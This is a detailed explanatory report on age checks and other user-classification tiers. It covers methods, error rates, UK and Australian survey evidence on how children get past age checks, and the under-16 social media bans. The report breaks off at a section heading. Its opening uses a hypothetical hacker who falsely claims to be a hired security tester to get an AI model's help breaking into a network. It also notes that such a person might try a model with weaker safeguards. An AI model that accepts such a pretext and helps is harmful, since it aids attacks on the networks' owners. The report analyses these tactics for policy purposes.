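# How well user-classification safety tiers hold up when people misrepresent themselves

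## What are user-classification safety tiers?

Many online services set different safety restrictions for different users. A video site hides pornography from children, a social media app blocks messages from strangers for younger teenagers, and some AI companies give security professionals help that they deny to everyone else. In each case, the service classifies the user and then decides what to allow, so anyone who wants more than their class permits has a reason to misrepresent themselves.

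A 15-year-old signing up for a social media app might enter a date of birth that makes her 19, and the app would treat her as an adult from then on. This is not unusual. Biometric Update's *Kids are bypassing weak age assurance measure in droves* reports August 2024 research by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, in which 22 percent of 8- to 17-year-olds passed as 18 or over on social media.

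A hacker might ask an AI model for help breaking into a company's network, falsely claiming that he tests security for a living and that the company has hired him. A false account of one's role or purpose, given to obtain help, is a pretext. This one is hard to catch because an honest tester might type the same sentence. The girl lied about a fact that official documents record, but no single document covers both the hacker's job and his plan.

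### Evidence, rule and permissions

An access tier is a set of permissions and safeguards that a service applies to one class of users. To put someone in a tier, a service needs evidence about the user, a rule for assigning a class based on that evidence, and a list of what members of that class may do. In the girl's case, the evidence is the birth date she typed, the rule is that anyone whose date makes them 18 or older counts as an adult, and the permissions might include an unfiltered feed and messages from strangers.

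Keeping these parts separate helps because one can sometimes compensate for a weakness in another. No rule can determine her real age from a false birth date. But if the app also blocked messages from strangers on adult accounts until the user chose to allow them, she would gain less by lying.

The rule also has to cover users the service knows nothing about. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK data protection code that requires services likely to attract children to either treat every user as a child or find a reliable way to tell children from adults. Treating every user as a child makes lying about age pointless, but it also gives adults a children's service.

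Services also differ in when they check a user's age. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), some social media companies require a check only when a user tries to access restricted material, so most users are never checked. Others ask everyone for a date of birth, then use software to look through account activity for signs that a child lied about their age.

### What a lie costs

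Age assurance, in the broad sense, is any method of establishing a user's age or age band, from a tick box to a document check. UK law defines it more narrowly. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* notes that the statute does not count a user's bare statement of age as age assurance. To judge how well methods withstand false claims, it is useful to rank them by how much effort, expense or risk lying involves for the user.

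Self-declaration comes at the bottom. The user states an age, a role or a purpose, nobody checks, and the lie is free.

Age prediction (Ofcom calls it age inference) is software that infers an age band from how someone uses an account. To keep fooling it, a child has to keep behaving like an adult. At first, though, the software has no behaviour to work from, so the child doesn't have to do anything. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rejects the method for enforcing a minimum age because a child must already have joined the service and used it for some time before the software can infer their age.

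Age estimation infers a person's age from a physical feature, usually the face. To pass as older, a 15-year-old has to present an older-looking face, or the system has to overestimate her age. Many services add liveness detection, which tests whether a real person, rather than a picture, is in front of the camera.

Checks on payment or phone ownership rely on an age check that another company has already made. UK card issuers must confirm that credit card applicants are adults, and UK mobile networks block adult sites until customers prove they are adults. Someone lying about their age would need another person's card or phone, but may not need much more. Ofcom warns that having card details is not evidence that the user is the cardholder, and suggests sending a one-time passcode to the owner.

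Identity verification checks a person against an official document or record. Online, software usually compares a photo ID with a picture taken on the spot. Someone misrepresenting themselves needs a forged or borrowed document and a way to pass the comparison, and in many countries also risks prosecution.

In the top tier, an organisation such as an employer, university or professional body vouches that the user is who and what they claim to be. A liar has to deceive the organisation or recruit someone inside it. Vouching gives good protection when the organisation has a reputation to lose, but very little when whoever vouches is on the applicant's side. Geist (2026), in *Ofcom Did the Work Canada Plans to Skip*, quotes Ofcom's explanation that it rejected parental consent as a check at 16 because some parents give a wrong age to help their children past the restriction.

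The ordering is rough, and how a service carries out a check can matter more than which check it chose. A check that accepts a photo of a passport without comparing it to the user's face may well be easier for a child to get past than a face scan with good liveness detection.

### Age, identity, profession and intent

Checking a passport against the user's face establishes their age and identity, but not their occupation or intentions. It would expose the girl's lie but wouldn't stop the hacker, who could pass under his own name.

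People can prove their age without proving their identity. In an open banking check, a bank confirms, with the customer's consent, that the customer is over 18. Ofcom specifies that the service receives no other information, not even the date of birth. Proof of profession has to come from someone in a position to know, such as an employer, a client or a licensing body. A service can look up doctors and lawyers on registers, but most security testers aren't on one, so an honest tester has to rely on a contract or a letter from work.

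No authority certifies intent. A service can only gather indirect evidence, such as written permission from the network's owner, the account's past conduct, and whether the requests fit the stated job. Even perfect proof of profession doesn't establish intent, because a security tester with real credentials can attack a former employer. Identity verification ties a person's name to their actions, which may deter people who fear the consequences, but it doesn't prove what they plan to do.

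These facts also remain true for different lengths of time. Someone who has turned 18 stays over 18, but a job can end next month and a purpose can change halfway through a conversation. A different person can also start using the same account. Lueks and colleagues explain that, for the most harmful material, German law addresses this last problem by requiring both reliable identification and secure authentication each time the user returns.

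### False acceptance and false refusal

A check can fail in two directions. False acceptance means admitting someone who does not qualify, and false refusal means turning away someone who does. (In Ofcom's vocabulary these are false positives and false negatives.) Suppose that 1,000 people, 800 adults and 200 children, try an adults-only site, with these invented results:

| | Admitted | Refused | Total |
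|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Children | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The false acceptance rate is 10 percent (20 of 200 children), and the false refusal rate is 5 percent (40 of 800 adults). About one in 40 admitted users is a child.

That last figure depends heavily on the mix of adults and children who try to use the site. If 200 adults and 800 children try and the two error rates stay the same, the site admits 190 adults and 80 children, so three in ten of its admitted users are children. The share of people who pass a check is therefore a poor measure of its accuracy. At the services Ofcom examined, an average of 57.8 percent of users who completed a check between July and November 2025 were classified as adults. The rest included children who were correctly stopped and adults who were wrongly stopped, and Ofcom could not tell how many of them went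 on to pass another check.

Error rates usually describe a single attempt, and retries raise the chance that a child is wrongly admitted. If a check wrongly admits a particular child with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, her chance of getting in at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 10 percent, five attempts give her a 41 percent chance and ten give her 65 percent. Real attempts with the same face are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, criticises some platforms in *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) for letting under-16s repeat the same check until it returned an age of 16 or more.

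A service can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Services usually do this with a challenge age, an idea borrowed from shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are 18. In Ofcom's worked example, tests show a serious risk of judging a 17-year-old to be seven years older, so the service sets the challenge age at 25 and sends everyone who looks younger to a second, more accurate check. This lets fewer children through but requires many more young adults to show a document.

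This trade-off gets worse at lower age thresholds. Geist notes that even the best face-estimation software errs by nearly two years for teenagers, so a 15-year-old can easily pass for 17. Ofcom concluded that a minimum age of 16 would probably need a challenge age above 18. Most 16- and 17-year-olds would then fail the face scan even if they were honest about their age, and would need photo ID for access.

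### Four responses to a check

Someone who cannot honestly pass a check may give a false birth date or use a borrowed document. They may also bypass the check, for instance by using a virtual private network (VPN) to route their traffic through a country where it doesn't appear. Others may switch to a service without the check or give up.

Circumvention means reaching the restricted service by passing its check dishonestly or going round it. Moving to a service without a check is substitution, which Ofcom calls user migration. Displacement is circumvention and substitution combined, and cessation means giving up the restricted activity. The hacker has the same choices. He can give his pretext, phrase the request so that his job never comes up, try a model with weaker safeguards, or drop the idea.

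Different responses to age checks can look identical in a site's own traffic figures. Ofcom found that many pornography sites in the UK lost much of their traffic after introducing checks, while some sites without checks gained traffic. A visitor who disappears from a site's UK figures may have stopped visiting such sites, moved to a competitor, or started using a VPN to appear to be in another country, such as the Netherlands. The figures are also hard to interpret because many adults who could pass the check would rather leave than show a site their passport.

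Noncompliance, a service's failure to apply a check that the law requires, is separate from evasion, because a child who gets access this way has deceived nobody. In eSafety's survey of Australian parents, the most common explanation for a child keeping an account was that the platform had not yet asked for proof of age. Counting such children as evaders would understate both how well the checks work and how often companies fail to apply them.

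### The laws behind the evidence

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has required sites that publish their own pornography to check users' ages since January 2025. From 25 July 2025, the date given in Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), services where users share material with one another must also protect children. Any such service that does not prohibit pornography or content on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from it.

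Ofcom applies the term "highly effective" to the whole age-check process and sets no numerical pass mark. The method must be accurate in laboratory tests and robust in actual use, including against tricks that are easily available to children. It must also be reliable, giving reproducible results from trustworthy evidence, and fair across groups of users. Ofcom lists seven methods capable of meeting the standard for adults. The government plans a ban on under-16s holding social media accounts for spring 2027. For that ban, *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* (Jackson, 2026) lists only four methods: photo-ID matching, digital identity services, banking-based checks and facial age estimation.

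Australia has had such a rule since 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts, and eSafety has concentrated on ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Which steps are reasonable depends on the platform's circumstances, and the courts ultimately decide. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would double the maximum fine to A$99 million.

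In the United States, the rules come from the states and mainly cover pornography. Louisiana was the first to require age checks, from 1 January 2023. AVPA's *State laws for adult content* (2026), a list kept by the trade association of companies that sell such checks, counts at least 27 states by September 2026. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law on 27 June 2025, while accepting that it burdens adults' speech (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*). Louisiana's law applies only to sites where harmful material makes up a "substantial portion" of the total, defined as more than a third (Louisiana Legislature, 2023), so a general-interest site can host a good deal of pornography without checking anyone. Because the state laws took effect on different dates, researchers can compare browsing in states that have a check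 with browsing in states that do not yet have one.

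## How often do children get past age checks?

Estimates of how many UK children have got past an age check range from 5 to 39 percent. In Australia, which bars under-16s from having social media accounts, researchers estimated that only about 5 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the ban six months after it began. These figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Some counted every child who had ever entered a false birth date, and some counted children whose age nobody had checked.

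### The UK surveys

The most detailed UK data come from *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a BMG Research survey for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. BMG questioned 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 through online panels between 18 and 29 May 2026. Of these, 2,029 formed a nationally representative sample. The other 270 were extra participants who had recently used a VPN, and BMG weighted the answers so that they did not distort the totals.

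BMG asked the children whether they had "ever been successful in getting around age checks", and 39 percent said yes. Another 14 percent had tried and failed, so about three in four of those who tried had succeeded at least once. Older children were more likely to have succeeded (43 percent) than 11- and 12-year-olds (28 percent).

Parents gave a lower figure than children did. A quarter said their child had got past a check, and a fifth did not know. BMG matched parents' answers with their children's and found that in 14 percent of families, the child reported getting past a check and the parent was unaware of it.

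Two other UK figures are lower than BMG's. Internet Matters, an online safety charity, put the share at 32 percent, and Ofcom put it at 5 percent. In its July 2026 report, Ofcom concluded that circumvention "appears low", though it warned that reporting bias may hide some of it.

### What counts as getting round a check

The biggest difference is probably whether tick boxes count as age checks. BMG counted ticking a box and entering a birth date, as well as uploading an ID document and having software guess the user's age from their face. Weak checks were the most common, with 57 percent of children having encountered a tick box and 56 percent a request for their date of birth. Only 45 percent had encountered a stronger check, which BMG defines as a face scan, government ID, payment card or third-party identity app. BMG concluded that most of the circumvention children reported involved self-declaration.

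BMG did not publish a rate for the stronger checks alone, but its other results give a rough range. Of the children who had got round a check, 60 percent had met at least one stronger check at some point. That is about 23 percent of all children, though many of them may have beaten only a birth-date box. Among all children, 24 percent had got past a check by pretending to be someone else. When asked how, at most 22 percent of that group mentioned using another person's ID, altering an image or wearing a disguise, which puts the low end at about 5 percent of all children. Adding everyone who used a tool to change their apparent location would bring the total to 15 percent at most. These estimates are loose because many children declined to describe their methods. Still, one survey can produce a figure near Ofcom's or a figure near 40 percent, depending on what counts as a check.

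BMG's 39 percent also covers any child who has ever got past a check, so it includes a 17-year-old who typed a false birth date at 11, even if every check since has stopped her. The UK's duty to use stronger checks on social media had been in force for only ten months when BMG did its survey, so much of what the children remembered may have happened before the duty began. A question about the past month would give a lower figure and a better measure of the current checks.

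The difference in age range explains less. Ofcom's regular survey on age checks covers children from age 8, while BMG's started at 11. Even if BMG had included 8- to 10-year-olds and none of them had ever got round a check, its figure would have fallen only to about 27 percent, assuming equal numbers of children at each age.

These figures are self-reported, so they could be too low or too high. BMG usually reached a parent first, who then handed the device to the child, and children with a parent nearby may under-report what they do. Others may exaggerate. In Australia, researchers tested for this with a randomised-response question, in which chance determines which question a respondent answers, so no single answer reveals what that person does. This method put social media use among under-16s at 64.5 percent, close to the 63.8 percent found by asking them directly. That is reassuring for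 Australia, where children face no penalty for using the platforms, but it doesn't show how candid British children are in front of their parents.

Finally, a low evasion rate across all children might mean that strong checks are hard to get past, or only that few children have faced one. Among children aged 8 to 17 who had their own social media profile and said they had been asked to prove their age, Ofcom found that the share who had faced a check other than self-declaration rose from 25 percent in July 2025 to 43 percent in January 2026. Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements* presents these figures as percentages of all children, but the share among all children would be lower.

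### What happened to accounts in Australia

Australian researchers have mostly measured whether under-16s still have accounts or still use the platforms, and have focused less on how they manage it. The most informative study is the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), because it follows the same children over time. The regulator surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 in November and December 2025, around the time the ban began, and questioned 1,021 of them again in March and April 2026. The published results cover the 803 who were still under 16.

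The share of children with an account on at least one of the ten restricted platforms fell from 52.4 percent before the ban to 42.1 percent three months later, about four-fifths of the earlier share. Accounts fell most on YouTube (33.2 to 23.3 percent), with smaller falls on TikTok and Snapchat. The declines on Instagram and Facebook were too small to rule out chance.

Use fell even less than account ownership. Before the ban, 85.9 percent of the children had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks, and afterwards 81.5 percent had. Some of these children were borrowing a parent's or sibling's account, but others were probably watching YouTube without logging in, which the ban allows because it covers only accounts.

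The evaluation has no comparison group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Children tend to use more social media as they get older, so a small fall could conceal a larger effect. Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* describes a smaller study in which Australian researchers surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months after it took effect. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80 to 89 percent among 16-year-olds, whom the ban does not cover. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the ban cut daily use by about 18 percentage points rather than nine. That is a big assumption, since some of the 16-year-olds may have started daily use because they had just become old enough to have accounts. Among 12- and 13-year-olds, daily use hardly changed.

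eSafety also surveyed 898 parents for a compliance report in March 2026. According to a summary in Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, that report found that between 63 and 69 percent of under-16s had kept their accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. This may look much worse than the 42.1 percent in the evaluation, but keeping an account is only possible for a child who had one, whereas the 42.1 percent is a share of all children. On a similar basis, the evaluation gives a higher figure than the parents did. The number of children with a Snapchat account after the ban was 81 percent of the number before it, and for Instagram the figure was 89 percent. These ratios include newly opened accounts as well as old ones, and parents may not know about every account their child has. In the evaluation, the share of parents who were unaware that their child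 had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent.

The government also reports that 4.7 million accounts were removed. Crooked Timber's *The social media ban that wasn't*, a post on an academic blog, calls this figure "almost certainly bogus" because it implies two to four accounts for every child affected. The evaluation gives some support to this doubt. Its results for the ten platforms, counting at most one account per child on each, add up to about 136 actively used accounts per 100 children before the ban and 110 after it. That is a drop of about a quarter of an account per child, much less than two to four. The government's count could still be correct, because platforms may have removed millions of dormant or duplicate accounts and some children may have opened new ones. But the number of removed accounts is a very poor measure of how many children left.

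### From 25 percent to 5 percent

*Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of *Why Bans Fail*, reports the lowest adherence figures. It estimates that about 25 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds were adhering to the ban four months after it began, and about 5 percent two months later.

The April version explains how the team arrived at its first estimate. Between 8 March and 6 April 2026, it surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18, of whom 45 percent were 14 or 15. In that younger group, 63.8 percent had used a restricted platform in the past week. Among those aged 16 to 18, whom the ban does not cover, 87.1 percent had. The researchers assumed that the younger teenagers would have matched the older ones without the ban, and so calculated adherence as

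1 − 63.8 / 87.1 ≈ 27 percent.

A later policy brief by Bursztyn and colleagues, based on about 2,000 teenagers, put the figure at around 25 percent.

The estimate depends on the comparison group. Social media use rises with age, so using Australians aged 16 to 18 may set too high a baseline and exaggerate adherence. But when Bursztyn and colleagues instead used American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5 percent of whom had used one of the platforms in the past week, estimated adherence was 35 percent.

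A more serious problem is that use in the past week is a stricter test than the law applies. In the regulator's evaluation, nearly twice as many children used the restricted platforms as had accounts on them. A 15-year-old who watched one YouTube video without logging in would count as not adhering, though neither she nor YouTube had broken a rule. If the team calculated the later 5 percent the same way and against the same benchmark, about 83 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds would have used a restricted platform that week. It would not mean that 95 percent had an account, let alone had deceived a check.

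The fall from 25 to 5 percent is still large, and the researchers had predicted a decline. They argue that teenagers lose out if they leave a platform while their friends stay, so each will leave only after a certain share of peers has left. On average, teenagers said two in three of their peers would have to comply before they did. In the April survey, 14- and 15-year-olds believed that only 30 percent of their peers had complied.

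Suppose 25 in 100 teenagers have left, but only 20 are content to stay away when so few others have. Five go back, which makes staying away less attractive to the other 20, so some of them go back too. The decline stops only when the share still away equals the share content to stay away at that level. The April version estimated this share at about 15 percent, based on how many others teenagers said would have to stay away for them to do so. Adherence then fell well below that, so the theory correctly predicted a decline but underestimated its size.

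Other evidence fits this account without proving it. Among 14- and 15-year-olds who thought that more of their five closest friends than usual were still on the platforms, 80.9 percent had used one in the past week, compared with 36.5 percent of the rest. But friends tend to resemble each other, so this pattern could exist without any influence between them. Respondents also saw teenagers who stayed off the platforms as less popular, which would leave the most influential ones online. A simpler explanation for the decline, which may be true as well, is that teenagers who lost an account gradually opened new ones.

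### Deceived, mistaken or never asked

Judging how well age checks withstand lying requires looking at children who faced a check and got past it dishonestly. Many of the under-16s still on social media in Australia are not in that group.

The eSafety Commissioner asked children with accounts why they still had them and let them give more than one answer. The most common answer, from 50.2 percent, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. In addition, 37.1 percent said they had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2 percent said the platform had estimated their age incorrectly.

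These answers describe three different failures. A platform that never asks about age may be noncompliant, and one whose software judges a 14-year-old to be 16 has made a false acceptance, but the child may not have lied in either case. Only the children who listed a false age clearly lied, and the check they got past was self-declaration. Few children reported using a VPN or getting a parent's help to stay on the platform, which the regulator suggests may be because they had little need to.

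The April survey by Bursztyn and colleagues is consistent with this. In it, 64 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds had never had an account removed, and almost the same share, though not necessarily the same teenagers, had used a restricted platform in the past week. At most 36 in every 100 had lost an account, so even if all 36 had returned, at least 28 of the 64 recent users had never lost one. The true number is probably higher, but some of these teenagers may have deceived a check, so the figure doesn't show how many went unchallenged. The regulator's question about whether a platform had asked is a better measure of that.

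The UK has a similar problem. Ofcom found that some of the social media services children use most rely on software that predicts age, and that in some cases the software may have failed to identify large numbers of children. BMG's survey would count a 12-year-old as having got round a check if she entered a false birth date when she joined and the software never flagged her. Her answer would be accurate, but it would not be evidence of how well a face scan or an ID check works.

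### One population, several evasion rates

An invented example shows how much the rate depends on which children are counted. Suppose a country has 1,000 children under 16, and 500 of them have social media accounts when a ban begins. The platforms ask 250 of the 500 to prove their age. Of those, 100 deceive the check and keep their accounts, and 150 lose their accounts and stay off. The platforms never ask the remaining 250.

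| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many children have deceived a check? | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| How many of the original account holders have deceived a check? | 100 of 500 | 20% |
| How many of those who still have accounts deceived a check? | 100 of 350 | 29% |
| How many of the children who faced a check deceived it? | 100 of 250 | 40% |
| How many of the original account holders still have accounts? | 350 of 500 | 70% |

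All five answers are correct, and a journalist could report any of them as the rate at which children evade the ban. Only the 40 percent figure measures how well the check withstands deception. The 70 percent figure measures how well the ban is working, and it consists mostly of children whom no platform asked to prove their age.

Now suppose that the platforms challenge all 500 account holders with the same check, and that 40 percent again deceive it. The number of children who have deceived a check doubles from 100 to 200, so a survey of all children would find that evasion had risen from 10 to 20 percent. But the ban is also more effective, because checking every account holder reduces the number of children with accounts from 350 to 200.

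A real survey shows the same effect. AdNews' *Most under 16’s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports research by Pureprofile, a commercial survey company, in which 31 percent of Australian children had had their face scanned to check their age. Close to half of those said they passed as older than 16. That is about 15 percent of all the children surveyed, but it means the scans failed nearly half the time, which is very poor. Pureprofile also found that 78 percent of under-16s were still using social media, about five times as many as said they had passed a scan.

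The UK figures shift less, because most children have met some kind of check. BMG's figure rises from 39 percent of all children to 50 percent of those who had ever met one. It still mainly reflects checks that rely on tick boxes and birth dates. No UK survey described here reports what share of the children who recently faced a strong check deceived it, which is the figure that would matter most.

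### Enforcement in autumn 2026

In Australia, attention has turned to platforms that did not ask children their age. In October, the regulator was preparing a case against four companies, according to *Australia set to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, Bloomberg reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). The law requires platforms to take reasonable steps, so a company will probably find it harder to defend never asking a child's age than missing a clever deception.

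*Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the High Court began hearing two constitutional challenges to the ban on 3 November. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, argues that the ban infringes young people's implied freedom of political communication. Reddit raises concerns about privacy and political expression, and disputes its inclusion among the restricted platforms. As part of its continuing evaluation, the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, scheduled further surveys for June and July 2026 and for November and December. These should show whether the decline that Bursztyn and colleagues found also appears in the regulator's sample.

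The UK hopes to leave fewer accounts unchecked when its own ban on under-16s begins. *Ofcom names four age checks for the UK’s under-16 social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the ban is due to start in March 2027 on ten of the biggest platforms, and that many adults will have to pass a check too. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out which methods can tell whether someone is 16. Ofcom ruled out credit card, mobile network and email checks because they only show that a user is 18. Ofcom estimates that about 94 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID and about 90 percent have a bank account, so a minority of those old enough to join may struggle to prove their age.

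Ofcom accepts that no single method removes the risk of circumvention, and wants app stores, operating systems and devices to add their own protections. If most accounts require a strong check from next spring, the share of British children who have got past one by deception will probably rise, because many more will have faced one.

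## Which methods work against which checks?

Children most often get past age checks by giving a false birth date, which works only when a service asks for nothing more. How often they use each method depends on which checks they meet, so it will probably change as services adopt stronger checks.

### How common each method is

Of the UK children who told BMG Research that they had got past a check, 63 percent had posed as someone else, 27 percent had used settings or tools to appear to be in another country, and 22 percent had done something else. Many children declined to explain in their own words what they had done, and BMG does not make clear whether its percentages include them. A child who borrowed a parent's passport may be less willing to admit it than one who typed a false date of birth, so the survey may understate how often children use the more serious methods.

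The Australian figures come from a survey of 507 teenagers by Bursztyn and colleagues. They present the figures as the most common workarounds, but they asked respondents whether they knew of any ways that "people your age" get round the ban. The answers therefore measure how well known each method is, which may differ from how widely it is used.

| Method | UK: share of children who had posed as someone else | Australia: share of teenagers who knew of the method |
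|---|---|---|
| False age or birth date | 45% | 57% (lying about age), 44% (new account with a false birth date) |
| Relative's document or account | 11% (document) | 42% (account) |
| Changed location | Counted separately | 30% (VPN) |
| Altered image or disguise | 6% | Not asked |
| Another person's document | 5% | Not asked |

Giving a false birth date ranks first in both the UK and Australia, but the order after that differs. In the UK, 27 percent of the children who had got past a check had changed their apparent location, and only about 7 percent had used a relative's document. In Australia, more teenagers knew about borrowing a family account than about using a VPN.

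Surveys like these provide little evidence about why children prefer one method to another. For *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues (2026) asked 15 Australians aged 12 to 16 about this in five focus groups between December 2025 and February 2026. A group of 15 recruited through school newsletters cannot show how common a method is, but the children explained what they had tried, what they had not bothered to try and what had stopped them.

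### False birth dates

Anyone who knows which birth dates are accepted can pass a check that only asks for one. The children in the focus groups treated lying about their birth date as routine. One 16-year-old girl told the researchers, "No one puts down their real date of birth."

Some had started lying years earlier, because platforms already had a minimum age of 13. A false birth date given to get past one age limit can also get a user past a later one. In an example from eSafety, a 12-year-old signs up as a 14-year-old, so when the ban begins two years later, the platform's records show her as 16. She doesn't have to lie again, and the platform has no reason to question her age unless it checks something other than the date she gave.

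Age prediction is meant to catch such accounts, but in the first months of the ban, eSafety found that some platforms were not using it to enforce the age limit. Others used software that seemed to need months rather than weeks to flag an account with confidence. Most platforms also had no stronger check at or near sign-up, so a child who lost an account could open another with a false birth date and use it until the software flagged it. One 13-year-old in the focus groups had done this on TikTok.

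A few platforms did better. Some logged out all their Australian users and required an outside age check before letting them back in. Others compared the stated birth date with the age range that Apple's app store associates with the user's device. This catches a child whose parents gave her true age when they set up her phone, but not one who is using an adult's tablet.

### Relatives' documents and accounts

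A document check establishes that a document exists and that the person named on it is old enough. Lueks and colleagues rate the assurance as high because it rests on official records. Some systems read a chip in the document, which gives a stronger guarantee that the data are correct than a photograph does. But a son could still use his mother's passport. Comparing the user's face with the document is meant to prevent this, but it may fail when the borrower looks like the owner, as a younger brother or sister might.

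Checks through a bank or another company that already knows the user's age have a similar gap. They test whether the user can log in to that company's service, so a parent can defeat them without forging anything by approving the request for a child.

Borrowing a parent's whole account is simpler still, because the child never faces a check. The parent may have proved their age honestly, and the account's history may look like an adult's because an adult uses it too. To detect this, a service has to notice that two people share the account, which is harder than noticing that a child is using one alone.

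Among UK children who had encountered each kind of check, 86 percent thought uploading government ID was effective at keeping out people their age, compared with 73 percent for face scans and 50 percent for entering a birth date. These are opinions rather than measurements of how well the checks work, but they suggest that many children see a real difference between stating an age and having to prove it.

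### Parents as helpers and enforcers

Parents can make a strong check fail, but most UK children do not report that theirs do. In BMG's survey, 4 percent of all children said a parent had actively helped them get round a check. Of those who had got past one, 10 percent had learned how from a parent or guardian, far fewer than had learned from friends. (BMG's report gives the share for friends as 50 percent in its summary and 59 percent in its main text.)

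Parents were more involved with VPNs. Of the children who had used one, 22 percent had a parent's help setting it up, and 43 percent of current users said a parent paid for it. The most common reason children gave for using a VPN was to keep their online activity private, so these parents weren't necessarily helping with evasion.

In Australia, Bursztyn and colleagues found that 25 percent of under-16s still using restricted platforms kept their access with help from a parent, older sibling or other adult. This figure is not comparable with the UK's 4 percent because it covers more kinds of helper and leaves out children who had stopped using the platforms.

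Parents also enforce the rules, sometimes more effectively than the platforms. One girl in the focus groups skipped a face scan because she didn't know whether her parents would allow it. A 15-year-old boy said parents have more power than the government because a mother can take away an iPad and delete the app. In eSafety's survey of parents whose child no longer had at least one account, 26.6 percent said a parent or carer had closed it. Of the UK children who had got past a check, 39 percent said they would be less likely to do it again if the service notified their parents.

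Some platforms made it easier for a parent to support a child's lie about their age than to correct it. According to eSafety, these platforms asked a parent reporting an underage child for proof of the relationship, such as a lawyer's letter, but did not ask for the same proof from someone vouching that a child was 16 or over.

### Changed locations

A VPN lets users avoid the age check altogether, so the strength of the check makes no difference. A service can prevent this by checking everyone, wherever they appear to be, but that also imposes the check on people whose country does not require it.

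In BMG's survey, 6 percent of all 11- and 12-year-olds had got past a check by changing their apparent location, compared with 13 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 11 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds. Among those who explained how, 60 percent had used a VPN and 17 percent had changed the region settings of a device or app.

The last time they changed location, 35 percent of children who had done so were trying to reach adult content, such as pornography or violent material, compared with 20 percent of those who had posed as someone else. Children who posed as someone else were most often trying to join social media platforms for which they were too young (41 percent). One likely reason for the difference is that many adult sites can be viewed without an account, so location is most of the information the site has about a visitor. A social media platform can also use the user's stated age,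 activity and contacts.

Figures for general VPN use greatly overstate this kind of evasion. Only 22 percent of the UK children who had used a VPN gave reaching age-restricted websites, apps or games as a reason. In the Australian focus groups, children knew about VPNs but had found easier ways to keep their accounts. More children may turn to VPNs if platforms block those easier ways, so low use early in the ban is weak evidence that VPNs don't matter.

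### Altered appearance and honest mistakes

Only 6 percent of the UK children who had posed as someone else mentioned using an altered image or a disguise, partly because few had needed one. Just 26 percent of all children had ever encountered a face scan. In the Australian focus groups, where platforms had been scanning faces because of the ban, several children described changing how they or their friends looked to the camera, which sometimes worked. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026), a security assessment from the Politecnico di Milano, gave age estimation a low robustness rating because attempts to deceive it succeeded against more than three-quarters of the providers tested.

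Many children do not need a disguise, because the software can overestimate their age without one. Researchers usually report accuracy as the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age in either direction.

The largest independent tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran companies' software on millions of photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. In the version updated in August 2025, the better algorithms misjudged the ages of people aged 18 to 24 by about two to three years on average, and the weakest by more than five. Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of photograph. One algorithm had an average error of 2.8 years on arrest photos and 10.5 years on visa photos, so a good score on one set doesn't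 guarantee accuracy on photos from a teenager's phone.

Results for children are somewhat better, at least for the leading software. The British company Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16 in NIST's October 2024 results, at 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline* reports that by July 2025, Yoti's own tests put its error for ages 13 to 17 at 1.1 years. The two figures come from different tests and software versions, so they do not show how much the software improved.

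Australia's government-funded trial had similar results. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) covered 13 age-estimation suppliers and reports that the best systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* describes a *Guardian* analysis of the trial's data that found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background. Young people from these groups are therefore more likely to pass wrongly, and older ones are more likely to be turned away. The trial had reported no significant disparity across skin tones, though it acknowledged that Indigenous people were underrepresented in the software's training data. The UK technology department's *Age Assurance Data Access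 Study* (DSIT, 2026) also identifies gaps in training and testing data as a problem for facial age estimation.

The NIST error rates describe people who were not trying to deceive the software. Hanaoka and colleagues did not measure the effects of disguises, cosmetics, or presenting a face to the camera more than once. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how the software performs when a child is determined to pass.

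### Raising the pass mark

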